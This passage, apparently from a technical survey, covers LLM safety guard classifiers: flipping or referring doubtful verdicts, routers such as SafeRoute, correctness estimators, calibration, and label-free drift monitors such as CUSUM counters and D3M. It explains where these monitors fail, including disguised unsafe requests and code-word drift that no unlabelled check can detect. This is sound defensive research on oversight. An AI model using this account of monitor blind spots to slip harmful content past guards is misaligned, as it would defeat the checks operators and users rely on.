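The classifiers that RCV corrected date from 2023 and 2024. Its largest proportional gain was on the weakest classifier, Beaver on PKU-SafeRLHF, and its smallest was on the strongest, WildGuard on WildGuardMix, so RCV may have less to correct in newer guards. It may also work less well on guards that reason in writing before they answer. When such a guard gives its verdict, its hidden state also reflects the reasoning it has just written, so a probe may find little there that contradicts a wrong conclusion. Sandoval and Topcu did not test any guards of this kind.

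## When should a doubtful verdict go to a larger model or a person?

When a verdict's estimated probability of being wrong is close to one half, reversing it gains little. An operator can instead refer it to a more reliable judge, such as a larger guard model or a human reviewer. Each referral takes time and money, so the operator needs a rule for choosing which verdicts to refer.

### Coverage, selective risk and AURC

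Selective classification means accepting a classifier's output only when it seems reliable enough. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on how best to balance errors against rejections. With a guard model, the operator accepts a verdict if its estimated probability of being correct reaches a threshold, and otherwise refers it to a larger model or a person.

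Coverage is the share of verdicts that the operator accepts. Selective risk is the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. The invented example below sorts ten verdicts by their estimates. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the operator accepts that verdict and all those above it.

| Estimated probability of being correct | Verdict | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
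| 0.98 | right | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.96 | right | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.93 | right | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.90 | right | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.85 | wrong | 0.5 | 0.200 |
| 0.78 | right | 0.6 | 0.167 |
| 0.70 | right | 0.7 | 0.143 |
| 0.62 | wrong | 0.8 | 0.250 |
| 0.45 | right | 0.9 | 0.222 |
| 0.30 | wrong | 1.0 | 0.300 |

A threshold of 0.75 accepts six verdicts, one of them wrong, so coverage is 0.6 and selective risk is 0.167. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the last column over all possible thresholds, here 0.128. Sorting the verdicts at random would give 0.3 on average, the overall error rate. A perfect order, with the three errors at the bottom, would still give 0.065. AURC therefore depends on how often the classifier is wrong as well as on how well the estimates rank its verdicts.

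### Flip or refer?

Suppose a wrong final verdict has a loss of 1, whether it is a false positive or a false negative, a referral adds a loss of r, and the reviewer is wrong with probability h. For a verdict with error probability e, the expected loss is e if the operator keeps it, 1 − e if the operator flips it, and r + h if the operator refers it. Referring is best when r + h is smaller than both e and 1 − e.

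With r = 0.10 and h = 0.05, the operator should keep verdicts with e below 0.15, refer those between 0.15 and 0.85, and flip those above 0.85. If r + h is 0.5 or more, referring never helps, so the operator is left with the flip rule that Sandoval and Topcu use in RCV.

Flipping verdicts leaves some errors that a good reviewer could fix. After the operator flips every verdict with e above one half, each verdict is still wrong with probability equal to the smaller of e and 1 − e. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-Guard-3 still disagreed with the policy judge on 7.4% of items after correction. Sandoval and Topcu tested flipping but not referral.

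The choice also depends on how long the decision can wait. A larger model adds computation and a short delay, but a person may need minutes or hours, and the application has to block, release or hold the response in the meantime. Human review therefore suits decisions that can wait or that the operator can undo, such as suspending an account. For live responses, the practical options are usually flipping the verdict or using a larger model.

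### Predicting when a larger guard would help

In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a router, a small network that decides for each item whether to refer it from a small guard model, Llama-Guard-3-1B, to one with 8 billion parameters. The router is trained to identify items that the small guard gets wrong and the large guard gets right, because referral only helps in those cases.

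| Small guard | Large guard | Effect of referring |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Wasted computation |
| Right | Wrong | A new error |
| Wrong | Right | A corrected error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wasted computation |

Routing by a good estimate of the small guard's error would send every item in the last two rows to the large guard, including those the large guard also gets wrong. Lee and colleagues instead label an item 1 if the small guard is wrong and the large guard is right, and 0 otherwise.

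An oracle that always makes the right choice between the small guard and the large one shows how much such a router could achieve. On the WildGuardMix test set, the small guard had an F1 of 0.670 and the large guard, Llama-Guard-3-8B, had 0.705. The oracle reached 0.810 while using the large guard's verdict for 5.09% of items. It beats the large guard because it keeps the small guard's verdict on items that only the small guard gets right. The oracle can't be deployed, since it needs the reference label and both guards' verdicts.

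The real router takes as input the small guard's final-layer hidden state at the last token, which the guard has already computed. Few training examples are labelled 1, so Lee and colleagues had an LLM write seven paraphrases of each example and filled each batch with roughly equal numbers of both labels.

They compared the router with a rule based on entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in the small guard's score. The rule refers an item when the entropy exceeds 0.5 bits, meaning the probability of "unsafe" is between about 0.11 and 0.89. The table gives the F1 for identifying items where referral helps. The router was trained only on WildGuardMix, so the last four datasets are unfamiliar to it.

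| Test set | Entropy, 8B Llama Guard | Router, 8B Llama Guard | Entropy, 8B Granite Guardian | Router, 8B Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, prompts | 0.311 | 0.505 | 0.406 | 0.613 |
| WildGuardMix, responses | 0.295 | 0.543 | 0.318 | 0.614 |
| ToxicChat | 0.400 | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.489 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.417 | 0.350 | 0.364 | 0.326 |
| XSTest | 0.247 | 0.499 | 0.278 | 0.562 |
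| HarmBench | 0.409 | 0.512 | 0.435 | 0.559 |
| Average | 0.347 | 0.496 | 0.365 | 0.527 |

With the larger Llama Guard, the router beats entropy by an average of 0.22 on the two familiar sets and 0.11 on the four unfamiliar ones. It does worse than entropy on OpenAI Moderation with either large guard. The router thus keeps part of its advantage on new data, but an operator can't assume it will beat entropy in any particular new setting.

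An F1 near 0.5 also means the router makes many mistakes. If precision and recall were both 0.5, half of the referrals would be pointless or harmful, and the router would miss half of the errors that the large guard could fix. Still, Lee and colleagues report that the combined system performed about as well as the larger Llama Guard alone and added less latency than any other routing method.

Calibrating the small guard's score with temperature scaling lowered the average F1 of entropy routing from 0.347 to 0.166, probably because the flatter probabilities pushed many more items past the fixed cut-off.

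Two of the paper's ablations are relevant to RCV's design because they support using the guard's own final hidden state, though only for this target and one small guard. The router worked best with the small guard's last layer, whereas probes for LLM judges and agent records did best with middle layers. The router also overfitted severely when its input came from a separate text encoder, ModernBERT, instead of the guard.

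Lee and colleagues also prove a bound on the router's risk, meaning its average log loss:

risk of router ≤ risk of oracle + M·√P(router and oracle choose differently).

M is the root mean square difference between the two guards' losses. The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the router's and the oracle's losses can differ only on items that they route differently. If M is 1 and they route 4% of items differently, the router's risk is at most 0.2 higher than the oracle's. If they route 1% differently, it is at most 0.1 higher.

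In practice, the bound is too loose to judge a router. A router that never referred anything would differ from the oracle on only 5.09% of the WildGuardMix test items, which gives a gap of at most 0.23. Lee and colleagues also argue that more training data brings the router closer to the oracle, but they acknowledge that this is limited by how much information the small guard's hidden state contains about the large guard's verdict. Adding the large guard's hidden states made the router more accurate but made the system slower than running the large guard on everything.

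The study leaves out the option of flipping the small guard's verdict when it is almost certainly wrong. Flipping needs no second model and works even on items that both guards get wrong. The large guard helps most when the small guard's hidden state doesn't show whether its verdict is right.

### Estimating correctness from outside the classifier

SafeRoute and RCV both need hidden states, which customers of a commercial moderation service can't get. Privacy rules may also forbid staff to read the traffic. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a Microsoft study, addresses both restrictions with a separate model that estimates correctness from only the input and the verdict. It also tests a stricter case in which not even a model may process the text. The estimator then receives a 3,072-bit fingerprint, made by keeping only the sign of each number in a text embedding (a list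 of numbers representing the text's meaning) and adding noise.

An operator in this position can't label its own traffic, so the estimator has to learn from other data. Faulkner and colleagues simulated this with 13 public datasets covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injection, attempts to extract information and harmless prompts. They tested the estimator on each dataset after training it on the other twelve.

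The table shows how often the best estimator of each type correctly predicted whether a verdict was right. GPT-5.4's prompt included ten labelled examples. The fine-tuned model is Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. Small neural networks processed the embeddings and fingerprints.

| Guard | Guard's own accuracy | GPT-5.4 | Fine-tuned LLM | Embedding | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.58 | 0.840 | 0.734 | 0.726 | 0.591 |
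| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.68 | 0.789 | 0.761 | 0.706 | 0.671 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.69 | 0.827 | 0.762 | 0.703 | 0.721 |

The natural baseline assumes that every verdict is correct, so it is right as often as the guard is. GPT-5.4 improved on this by more than 25 points for the weakest guard and by 11 to 14 points for the two stronger ones. With Qwen3Guard, however, GPT-5.4's best version beat the baseline on only 6 of the 13 datasets.

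Flipping every verdict that the estimator calls wrong gives the right answer whenever the estimator is right, so these accuracy figures are also the accuracies of the corrected verdicts. With GPT-5.4, all three guards end up between 0.79 and 0.84, although their original accuracies were very different. This suggests that GPT-5.4 mostly judges the input for itself, which would explain why the weakest guard gains most. An operator who can run GPT-5.4 on every item could use it as the guard instead, though the study didn't test this.

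GPT-5.4 returned only a yes or no, so only the fine-tuned models and the small networks could be tested for calibration. None was well calibrated on unfamiliar data. The lowest average ECE was 0.206, for Phi-4 with gpt-oss-safeguard, compared with 0.011 to 0.014 for RCV's probes on familiar datasets. At that ECE, the average score can differ from the guard's true accuracy by as much as 20 points.

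The scores were more useful for ranking verdicts. Faulkner and colleagues pooled the held-out items and sorted them by score. The best estimator for each guard reduced AURC from 0.33–0.44 to 0.17–0.22. With these estimators, the highest-scoring 24 to 36% of verdicts could be accepted with an error rate of 10% among them, and the highest-scoring 38 to 52% with an error rate of 15%. With the fingerprints, only 14% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts could be accepted at a 10% error rate, and less than 2% for the other two guards.

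Even with the best estimator, keeping errors to 10% of accepted verdicts means referring about two thirds to three quarters of the traffic. Faulkner and colleagues used the test labels to find the thresholds that give this error rate. An operator without labels could rank its verdicts by doubtfulness but wouldn't know which threshold to use. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend the method for ranking and referral, not for estimating a guard's overall accuracy. Where privacy rules prevent people from reviewing the traffic, the doubtful verdicts could go to a stronger automated guard.

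### How calibration affects the number of referrals

A threshold chosen on old data can also produce far more referrals than planned. *UniGuard* tries to prevent this by calibrating the guard's confidence during training. Each case appears in several formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation and a record of an AI agent's actions. Training penalizes any gap between the guard's confidence on one version and the average probability it gives the correct label on the others, and it weights overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence.

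The paper compared guards trained with and without this penalty. Each guard had its own confidence threshold, set on development data to accept at least 80% of verdicts. That threshold stayed the same for the tests on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies.

| Benchmark | Accepted, without penalty | Accepted, with penalty | F1 on accepted items, without penalty | F1 on accepted items, with penalty |
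|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34.1% | 73.3% | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 41.9% | 78.4% | 79.9 | 67.2 |
| DynaBench | 40.7% | 75.9% | 85.4 | 82.3 |

An operator who receives 10,000 items a day and planned for at most 2,000 referrals would get about 5,800 to 6,600 without the penalty and 2,200 to 2,700 with it. The calibrated guard's accepted verdicts are less accurate because it accepts many harder items. The two guards have nearly the same F1 when they accept everything, so the penalty's main benefit is a predictable workload. The paper doesn't compare the guards at equal coverage, so it doesn't show whether the penalty also improves the ranking.

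### Limiting the errors that escape review

If people are allowed to read some of the traffic, their decisions can correct the threshold as they work. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that limits the share of all errors that nobody reviews. This share differs from selective risk. In the ten-verdict example, a threshold of 0.75 gives a selective risk of 17%, but one of the three errors goes unreviewed, so the share of errors missed is 33%.

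Reviewers check every verdict whose score is below the threshold, and they spot-check each of the others with a small probability γ. A correct verdict leaves the threshold unchanged. An error found below the threshold lowers it by η·α, where α is the target share of errors that escape review and η sets the step size. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold by η·(1 − γ − α)/γ.

With α = 0.10, γ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, the threshold falls by 0.001 when an error is found below it and rises by 0.17 when a spot check finds an error above it. The upward step is much larger because spot checks find only about one in 20 of the errors above the threshold.

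Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of escaping errors differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where n is the expected number of errors so far. In the example this bound is 120/n, so the expected share is within one percentage point of the target after 12,000 errors, or 200,000 items if 6% of verdicts are wrong. The guarantee holds even if the scores are badly calibrated or the traffic changes, although poor scores mean more reviews. Random review would have to cover 90% of items to meet the same target.

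The method's safety test used two sets of human-labeled LLM responses. GPT-5.4 voted eight times on whether each response was a refusal, and the share of votes for refusal was the score. Every unsafe response counted as an error. On SORRY-Bench, which has 7,040 items, the share of unsafe responses that the method missed was close to the target. On StrongREJECT, that share was slightly above the target for two of the method's three versions. StrongREJECT has only 1,361 items, about 290 of them unsafe, which is too few for a tight guarantee.

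*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) bounds selective risk instead. When its LLM judge is uncertain, the system searches the web for evidence and flags the case for human review only if the judge is still uncertain. A search can settle a question of fact but is less likely to help when the doubt is about how a policy applies.

### Can people handle the referrals?

Gibbs and colleagues assume that the reviewer is always right, but the cases that confuse a model may confuse people too. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports this similarity for 1,854 US adults and six reasoning models given the same kind of task, choosing which of two social media posts was more likely to violate a policy. A reviewer may therefore err much more often on referred items than on ordinary ones. If the reviewer's error rate h rises from 0.05 to 0.25 in the earlier cost example, referring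 is best only when the verdict's error probability is between 0.35 and 0.65.

Moderation by people and AI together also leaves errors. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers relabelled posts from Bluesky, a social network that uses both human and AI moderation. They judged 83.7% of the moderated posts unsafe, so in their view about one in six didn't violate the policy. They also judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe. These figures don't separate the human moderators' mistakes from the AI's.

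The best evidence on reviewing capacity comes from Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 and tested how well automated classifiers found the hateful ones. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall. The scores worked much better for ranking tweets, with about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2%.

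Reviewers would still have a lot to read, because only about 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Among 100,000 tweets, roughly 145 of the 3,200 with the highest scores would be hateful, or one in 22. When Tonneau and colleagues simulated review with the number of moderators Twitter had reported, it prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate speech, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% of exposure to hate speech in English would cost an estimated 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

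Tonneau and colleagues ordered the tweets for their simulated reviewers by combining each tweet's hate score with its early engagement, so that reviewers saw widely read tweets first. A chatbot's response usually has only one reader, so an operator would need another measure of potential harm, such as the severity of the harm category. A possible weapons recipe could then go to a reviewer before a possible insult, even if the verdict on the insult were more doubtful.

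## How can error estimates reveal drift without labels?

The thresholds for flipping or referring a verdict come from old labelled data, so they work only while live traffic resembles that data. Drift is a change over time in the traffic a classifier receives. Without current labels, an operator can't directly measure how drift affects adherence. But the correctness probe produces an error estimate for every item, and a change in these estimates may show that the classifier is making more mistakes.

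### Three kinds of drift

The standard definitions depend on which part of the data changes. Let x be an item and y its reference label.

- In covariate shift, the mix of items changes, but an item with given content is as likely to be unsafe as before. A hospital that adopts a chatbot might bring a wave of medical questions.
- In label shift, the share of unsafe items changes, but the unsafe items look like earlier unsafe items and the safe ones like earlier safe ones. Twice as many attacks of the familiar kinds would be an example.
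- In concept shift, the relation between x and y changes. A harmless word might become a code name for a drug, or the operator might rewrite its policy.

*Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) describes concept shift as typical of adversarial settings such as fraud detection. For a safety classifier, the kind of drift can depend on whether the monitor receives the text or the classifier's hidden state. A disguised request for a weapon is covariate shift in the text, because the wording is new but a careful annotator would have called it unsafe last year too. If the classifier gives the request a hidden state like that of a harmless story, that hidden state is now more likely to belong to an unsafe item, which is concept shift for a probe that receives only the hidden state.

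Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, point out that when a fixed, deterministic model's performance changes persistently, the data must have changed. But data can also drift without affecting performance, and an operator who treats every shift as harmful will retrain the model needlessly. A useful monitor therefore has to respond to changes that affect errors and ignore the rest.

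### Why the block rate misses harm

The simplest thing to monitor is the block rate, the share of items with the verdict UNSAFE. In the invented example from the first section, the classifier blocked 200 of 1,000 items and missed 48 unsafe ones. Suppose attack items, all unsafe, replace a tenth of this traffic, and the classifier blocks one in five of them. The 900 ordinary items produce 180 blocks and the 100 attack items produce 20, so the block rate is still 20%, but misses rise from 48 to about 123.

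Sandoval and Topcu give the general reason. When the classifier misses a harmful item, it lets the item through, so the block count doesn't rise. If the classifier had blocked none of the attack items, the block rate would have fallen to 18%, and the traffic would have looked safer than before.

### From scores to an error rate

The probe's scores provide an estimate of the errors themselves. Let S be the probe's estimate that a verdict is correct, and let A be 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the scores are calibrated within a verdict group, then for every score s

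Pr(A = 1 | S = s) = s.

Averaging both sides over all the scores in the group gives

average of S = Pr(A = 1).

The left side becomes the mean score, which the operator can compute without labels. The right side becomes the group's overall rate of correct verdicts, because averaging the rate at each score, weighted by how many verdicts have that score, counts every correct verdict once.

The invented example shows how this works. Suppose the probe gives only two different scores in each verdict group.

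| Verdict | Score | Items | Expected correct | Expected wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.97 | 760 | 737.2 | 22.8 |
| SAFE | 0.37 | 40 | 14.8 | 25.2 |
| UNSAFE | 0.96 | 160 | 153.6 | 6.4 |
| UNSAFE | 0.41 | 40 | 16.4 | 23.6 |

The mean error estimate is 48 / 800 = 0.06 for SAFE verdicts and 30 / 200 = 0.15 for UNSAFE verdicts. Weighting each by its share of the traffic gives the adherence:

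1 − (0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.15) = 0.922.

This matches the adherence computed earlier from the reference labels. The method is called confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), and Kivimäki and colleagues extend it to every measure that can be computed from the confusion matrix of verdicts and labels. The scores give an estimated 170 correctly blocked items and 48 misses, so the estimated recall is 170 / 218 = 0.78.

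The error estimates also show how far the number of misses in a batch can differ from its expected value. If each verdict is independent and has its own probability of being wrong, the number of misses among the 800 SAFE verdicts has a standard deviation of about 5.6, so a batch with 48 expected misses would usually contain between 37 and 59. Even with perfect calibration, the estimate for a few hundred items is therefore rough.

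Flipping a verdict with error probability e changes its expected error from e to 1 − e. RCV flips the 40 SAFE verdicts with a score of 0.37, which lowers their expected errors from 25.2 to 14.8, and the 40 UNSAFE verdicts with a score of 0.41, which lowers theirs from 23.6 to 16.4. Total expected errors fall from 78 to 60.4, so the corrected system's estimated adherence is 0.940.

### How drift breaks the estimate

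The identity requires scores that are calibrated on current traffic, but the operator calibrated them on old traffic. Suppose a new category of harm appears and adds 200 SAFE verdicts to the 800 in the example. The probe gives each one an error estimate of 0.10, but 30% of them are wrong. The estimated error rate for SAFE verdicts becomes (48 + 20) / 1,000 = 0.068, while the true rate is (48 + 60) / 1,000 = 0.108. The estimate rises, but by only a sixth of the true increase.

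If the probe had given the new items an error estimate of 0.04, the mean would have fallen to 0.056 and the classifier would have appeared to improve. Correcting verdicts doesn't help in either case, because no new item has an estimated error above one half.

Calibration can fail even when no kind of conversation becomes harder to classify. Suppose the verdicts with a score of 0.90 come from two kinds of conversation. The verdicts are right 95% of the time for the first kind and 70% for the second, and the first kind makes up 80% of the conversations. The score is calibrated, since 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. If the mix changes to half and half, only 82.5% of the verdicts with this score are correct.

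*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called PAPE. It gives more weight to old labelled items that resemble the new traffic, recalibrates the scores with those weights, and then applies CBPE. In the example, PAPE would give extra weight to the second kind of conversation. *Confidence-based monitoring* (Kivimäki, 2025) reports that PAPE gave the best estimates of accuracy, F1 and AUROC in a comparison of more than 900 dataset and model combinations built from US census data.

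PAPE has no guarantee under concept shift, or when new items fall outside the range of the old ones. Items from a new harm category may fall outside that range, and reweighting can't help if the old data contains nothing similar. CBPE also has no guarantee under concept shift. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022), which used CBPE to estimate F1 without labels, warns that under concept shift the method may underestimate changes in performance because it accounts only for changes in the population.

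The resulting error could be large. Luo and colleagues found that scores can become much less calibrated on unfamiliar prompts, and Kivimäki and colleagues found in experiments with synthetic data that the error in estimated accuracy often grew in proportion to the calibration error.

### Counting doubtful verdicts

For RCV's alarm, Sandoval and Topcu count how often low correctness scores occur and test whether they have become more frequent, rather than using the mean score to measure adherence. Each verdict group has two counters. One counts verdicts with a score below 0.5, which RCV flips, and the other counts verdicts with a score below 0.95, many of which RCV leaves unchanged.

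In the example, 40 of the 800 SAFE verdicts have scores below 0.95, a rate of 0.05. The new category adds 200 verdicts with a score of 0.90, all of which count as events. The rate rises to 240 / 1,000 = 0.24, while the mean error estimate rises only from 0.06 to 0.068. The counter registers the new items even though the probe's probabilities for them are wrong, because it only checks whether scores fall below the boundary. The counter with a boundary of 0.5 would miss this drift, because its rate falls from 0.05 to 0.04.

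An increase in missed harm should first appear as more events in the SAFE group, and an increase in over-blocking as more events in the UNSAFE group. The group that triggers an alarm therefore indicates which kind of error may be increasing.

**Accumulating evidence.** A counter needs a rule for distinguishing a lasting increase from a run of bad luck. RCV uses a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a higher event rate explains the data than the normal rate does. Suppose the normal rate is 0.05 and the test looks for a rise to 0.08. Each event then adds

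ln(0.08 / 0.05) = 0.470

to a running total, and each verdict that isn't an event adds

ln(0.92 / 0.95) = −0.032.

The two balance when events make up 0.032 / (0.470 + 0.032) = 0.064 of verdicts, or about one in 16. The total tends to rise above that rate and fall below it.

At the normal rate of 0.05, the total would lose about 0.007 per verdict on average, so it would be near −70 after 10,000 verdicts. If the rate then rose to 0.08, the total would gain only 0.008 per verdict on average and take more than 8,000 verdicts to return to zero. RCV avoids this delay by measuring the total from its lowest point so far. The evidence therefore never falls below zero, and a single event's contribution disappears after 15 verdicts without another event. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, test.

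The monitor raises an alarm when the accumulated evidence passes a threshold. With an invented threshold of 6, the alarm would take an average of about 740 verdicts after a rise to 0.08 and about 330 after a rise to 0.10. After a rise to only 0.06, which is below the break-even rate, an alarm would occur only by chance.

**Choosing the rates.** Sandoval and Topcu estimate the normal rate from a run-in, the first 2,000 items of the stream, which they assume to be free of drift. The sample is small, so the estimate is uncertain. If 1,600 of those items are judged SAFE and 80 of these are events, the best estimate is 0.05, but the true rate could plausibly be 0.06. To allow for this, they choose the smallest increase whose break-even rate is at the 99th percentile of the plausible range. In this case that percentile is about 0.064, so the test would look for a rise to roughly 0.08, as in the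 example.

The test is less sensitive for smaller verdict groups. With 400 UNSAFE verdicts in the run-in and the same event rate, the 99th percentile is about 0.08, so the test would be set to detect a rise to roughly 0.12. Evidence also builds up more slowly because fewer UNSAFE verdicts arrive. An increase in over-blocking may therefore have to be larger or last longer than an increase in misses before it triggers an alarm.

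Sandoval and Topcu set the four alarm thresholds by simulation. They use the run-in to generate 4,000 clean streams of 19,000 items, in 400 groups of ten. Each group has its own reference rate drawn from the plausible range. They accept a set of thresholds if at most 30% of the groups contain a false alarm. This is stricter than allowing a false alarm in 30% of the streams, because a false alarm in any one of the ten streams counts against the whole group.

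The 0.30 allowance is still generous, because an operator with 19,000 items a day could have a false alarm on as many as three days in ten. A lower allowance would require higher thresholds and delay the real alarms. The boundary of 0.95 involves a similar trade-off. On a harm category reserved for tuning, 0.97 worked as well as 0.95, 0.99 gave later alarms, and 0.90 exceeded the false-alarm allowance.

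The simulated streams can contain only the variation present in the run-in. An operator with 100,000 items a day collects a run-in of 2,000 in about half an hour, so ordinary differences between day and night, or between weekdays and weekends, could look like drift. Spreading the run-in over a week would make it more representative, but monitoring couldn't begin until the week was over.

An alarm shows that low scores have become more common, but adherence may not have fallen. The counters would have moved by exactly the same amount if only 2% of the verdicts in the new category had been wrong. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that adherence can also change without changing the event rates. For example, new items with a score of 0.96 would not count as events even if half of the verdicts on them were wrong.

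The mix of verdicts can also change while the event rates within each group stay the same. If the share of UNSAFE verdicts in the example doubled to 40% and each group kept its error rate, adherence would fall from 0.922 to 0.904, but no counter would change. The block rate would reflect the shift immediately, so it is worth monitoring alongside the counters.

### What other label-free methods assume

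*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents average thresholded confidence (ATC), a method that also counts low scores but converts the count into an error rate. The operator chooses a threshold so that the share of old labelled items scoring below it equals the classifier's error rate on those items. If the classifier is wrong on 7.8% of the old items, 7.8% of them must score below the threshold. If 12% of new items then score below it, the estimated error rate on the new items is 12%.

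ATC doesn't need calibrated probabilities, but it assumes that the same threshold remains right after the shift. Garg and colleagues found that its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across a range of image and text datasets. But in the example above, the new items score 0.90, well above the threshold, so ATC's estimated error rate over all verdicts would fall from 7.8% to 6.5% while the true rate rose to 11.5%.

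The ranking of methods also depends on the data. Kivimäki and colleagues tested binary classifiers under covariate shift and found that a plain average of confidence scores often beat more complex estimators, including ones that had outperformed it in earlier studies. They also note that those studies estimated accuracy on thousands of items at a time, whereas a monitor often has only hundreds.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes the method most similar to RCV's counters. It trains a second model to predict the main model's error and flags items whose predicted error is above a cut-off. It uses labelled data to choose a cut-off that catches as many high-error items as possible while keeping the share of mistaken flags below a limit, such as 20%.

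The monitor then compares the share of flagged items with its earlier value. Suppose the second model correctly flags 8% of the labelled items as errors and flags another 2% by mistake. If it flags 18% of live items, and still flags at most 2% of them by mistake, at least 16% must be correctly flagged errors, twice the earlier share. The monitor raises an alarm if the increase in flagged items is too large to be chance variation in the sample.

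Amoukou and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. The proof uses a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals that are all valid at once, so the operator can check after every item. The guarantee assumes that mistaken flags don't become more common. A harmless new topic could violate this assumption by causing the second model to wrongly flag more items, and the operator couldn't tell without labels.

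Their experiments support counting high estimates instead of averaging them. On thousands of simulated shifts in four tabular datasets, the counting method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A version that tracked the mean estimated error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The error estimators were poor at predicting the exact size of an error, but they could still separate high errors from low ones. On natural differences between US states and years in census data, both methods detected fewer harmful shifts and the gap between them was wider, with counting detecting 48% and the mean 1%.

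This test averages over all items since monitoring began, so it can be slow to respond to a late change. If the error rate is 6% for 10,000 items and 12% for the next 1,000, the overall average is only 6.5%. RCV's evidence starts again from its lowest point, so a long quiet period doesn't dilute the evidence of a new campaign.

**Disagreement between models.** *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, which uses disagreement between models instead of error estimates. D3M trains a model whose last layer represents a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set. For each batch of new items, it samples many versions of the last layer, measures how often each version's predictions differ from the main model's, and records the largest disagreement rate. It repeats this on batches of familiar data to find the normal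 range. It raises an alarm if the new batch's rate is in, for example, the top 10% of the rates for familiar batches.

D3M is based on the idea that models can agree on familiar items, because the training data determined the answers, but disagree on new items that the training data left undecided. With batches of 50 items, it detected harmful shifts 69% of the time on heart disease records, 74% on a set of everyday images and 99% on images of lymph node tissue. Nguyen and colleagues did not test it on language models. It would fail for a safety classifier if every sampled version judged the same disguised attack safe, because there would be no disagreement to detect.

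D3M's theory covers an idealized version that searches every model with a low error on the old data, and it assumes that the labelling rule hasn't changed. If the deployed model's error rises under these conditions, at least one of the models searched must disagree with it more on the new data than on the old, because the true labelling rule is one of them. But D3M compares the largest disagreement on each dataset, and another model may already disagree with the deployed model just as much on the old data. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in this case the chance of detecting the rise in error stays close to the false-alarm rate, even with more data.

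The converse, that more disagreement means more error, has a weaker basis. Its proof requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's original error rate and κ is an upper bound on how much the probability of any set of inputs has changed. The inputs on which two models disagree form one such set, so disagreement can't rise by more than κ and the condition is never met. A harmless shift can thus increase disagreement and cause a false alarm.

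### Why unlabelled data can't settle the question

These methods fail in different situations, but combining them would still leave some situations where they all fail. Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, we can determine its accuracy on new data only if exactly one relation between items and labels is consistent with the old labelled data, the new unlabelled data and our assumptions about the shift.

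Suppose a new word appears in 5% of conversations and the classifier passes all of them. These verdicts are all correct if the word is the name of a game, and all wrong if it is a code name for a drug. The text, hidden states, verdicts and scores are identical in both cases, so any calculation from unlabelled data gives the same result. A monitor that relies on such a calculation will therefore either raise a false alarm in the first case or miss the errors in the second.

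The ambiguity remains even when the operator knows that the shift is either covariate shift or label shift. In the example where the share of UNSAFE verdicts doubles from 20% to 40%, covariate shift means, to an operator who sees only the verdicts, that each kind of verdict is as reliable as before. In that case 9.6% of verdicts are wrong, an adherence of 0.904. Under label shift, the classifier still flags 78% of unsafe items and 3.8% of safe ones as UNSAFE. A 40% share of UNSAFE verdicts then means that about 49% of the traffic is unsafe and 12.7% of verdicts are wrong, an adherence of 0.873.

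Hidden states contain more information than verdicts and can rule out some of these explanations, but not all, because an item's reference label may depend on facts the classifier never learned. Every label-free alarm therefore depends on an assumption about how new errors will look. For RCV, the assumption is that new errors will produce more scores below 0.5 or 0.95.

### Adding a few labels

A small number of current labels removes the need for such an assumption. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines them with a much larger number of synthetic labels from another model. The method uses the true labels to measure how far off the synthetic ones are, then subtracts the difference.

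For example, suppose an LLM judge's labels imply that the classifier has an error rate of 8% on 1,500 live items. People also label 100 other items, chosen at random. On those, the classifier's error rate is 12% according to the people and 9% according to the judge. The judge's labels therefore make the error rate 3 points too low, and the corrected estimate is 8% + 3% = 11%. This correction is right on average even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge makes the estimate noisier. The method can also learn from past data how much weight to give the judge's labels.

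The limit on false alarms then holds for any kind of drift and any quality of judge, as long as the labelled items are a random sample of the traffic. Labels from a queue of doubtful verdicts, as in the previous section, would not qualify on their own, because they leave out the confident mistakes. The guarantee doesn't cover how quickly an alarm follows a harmful change.

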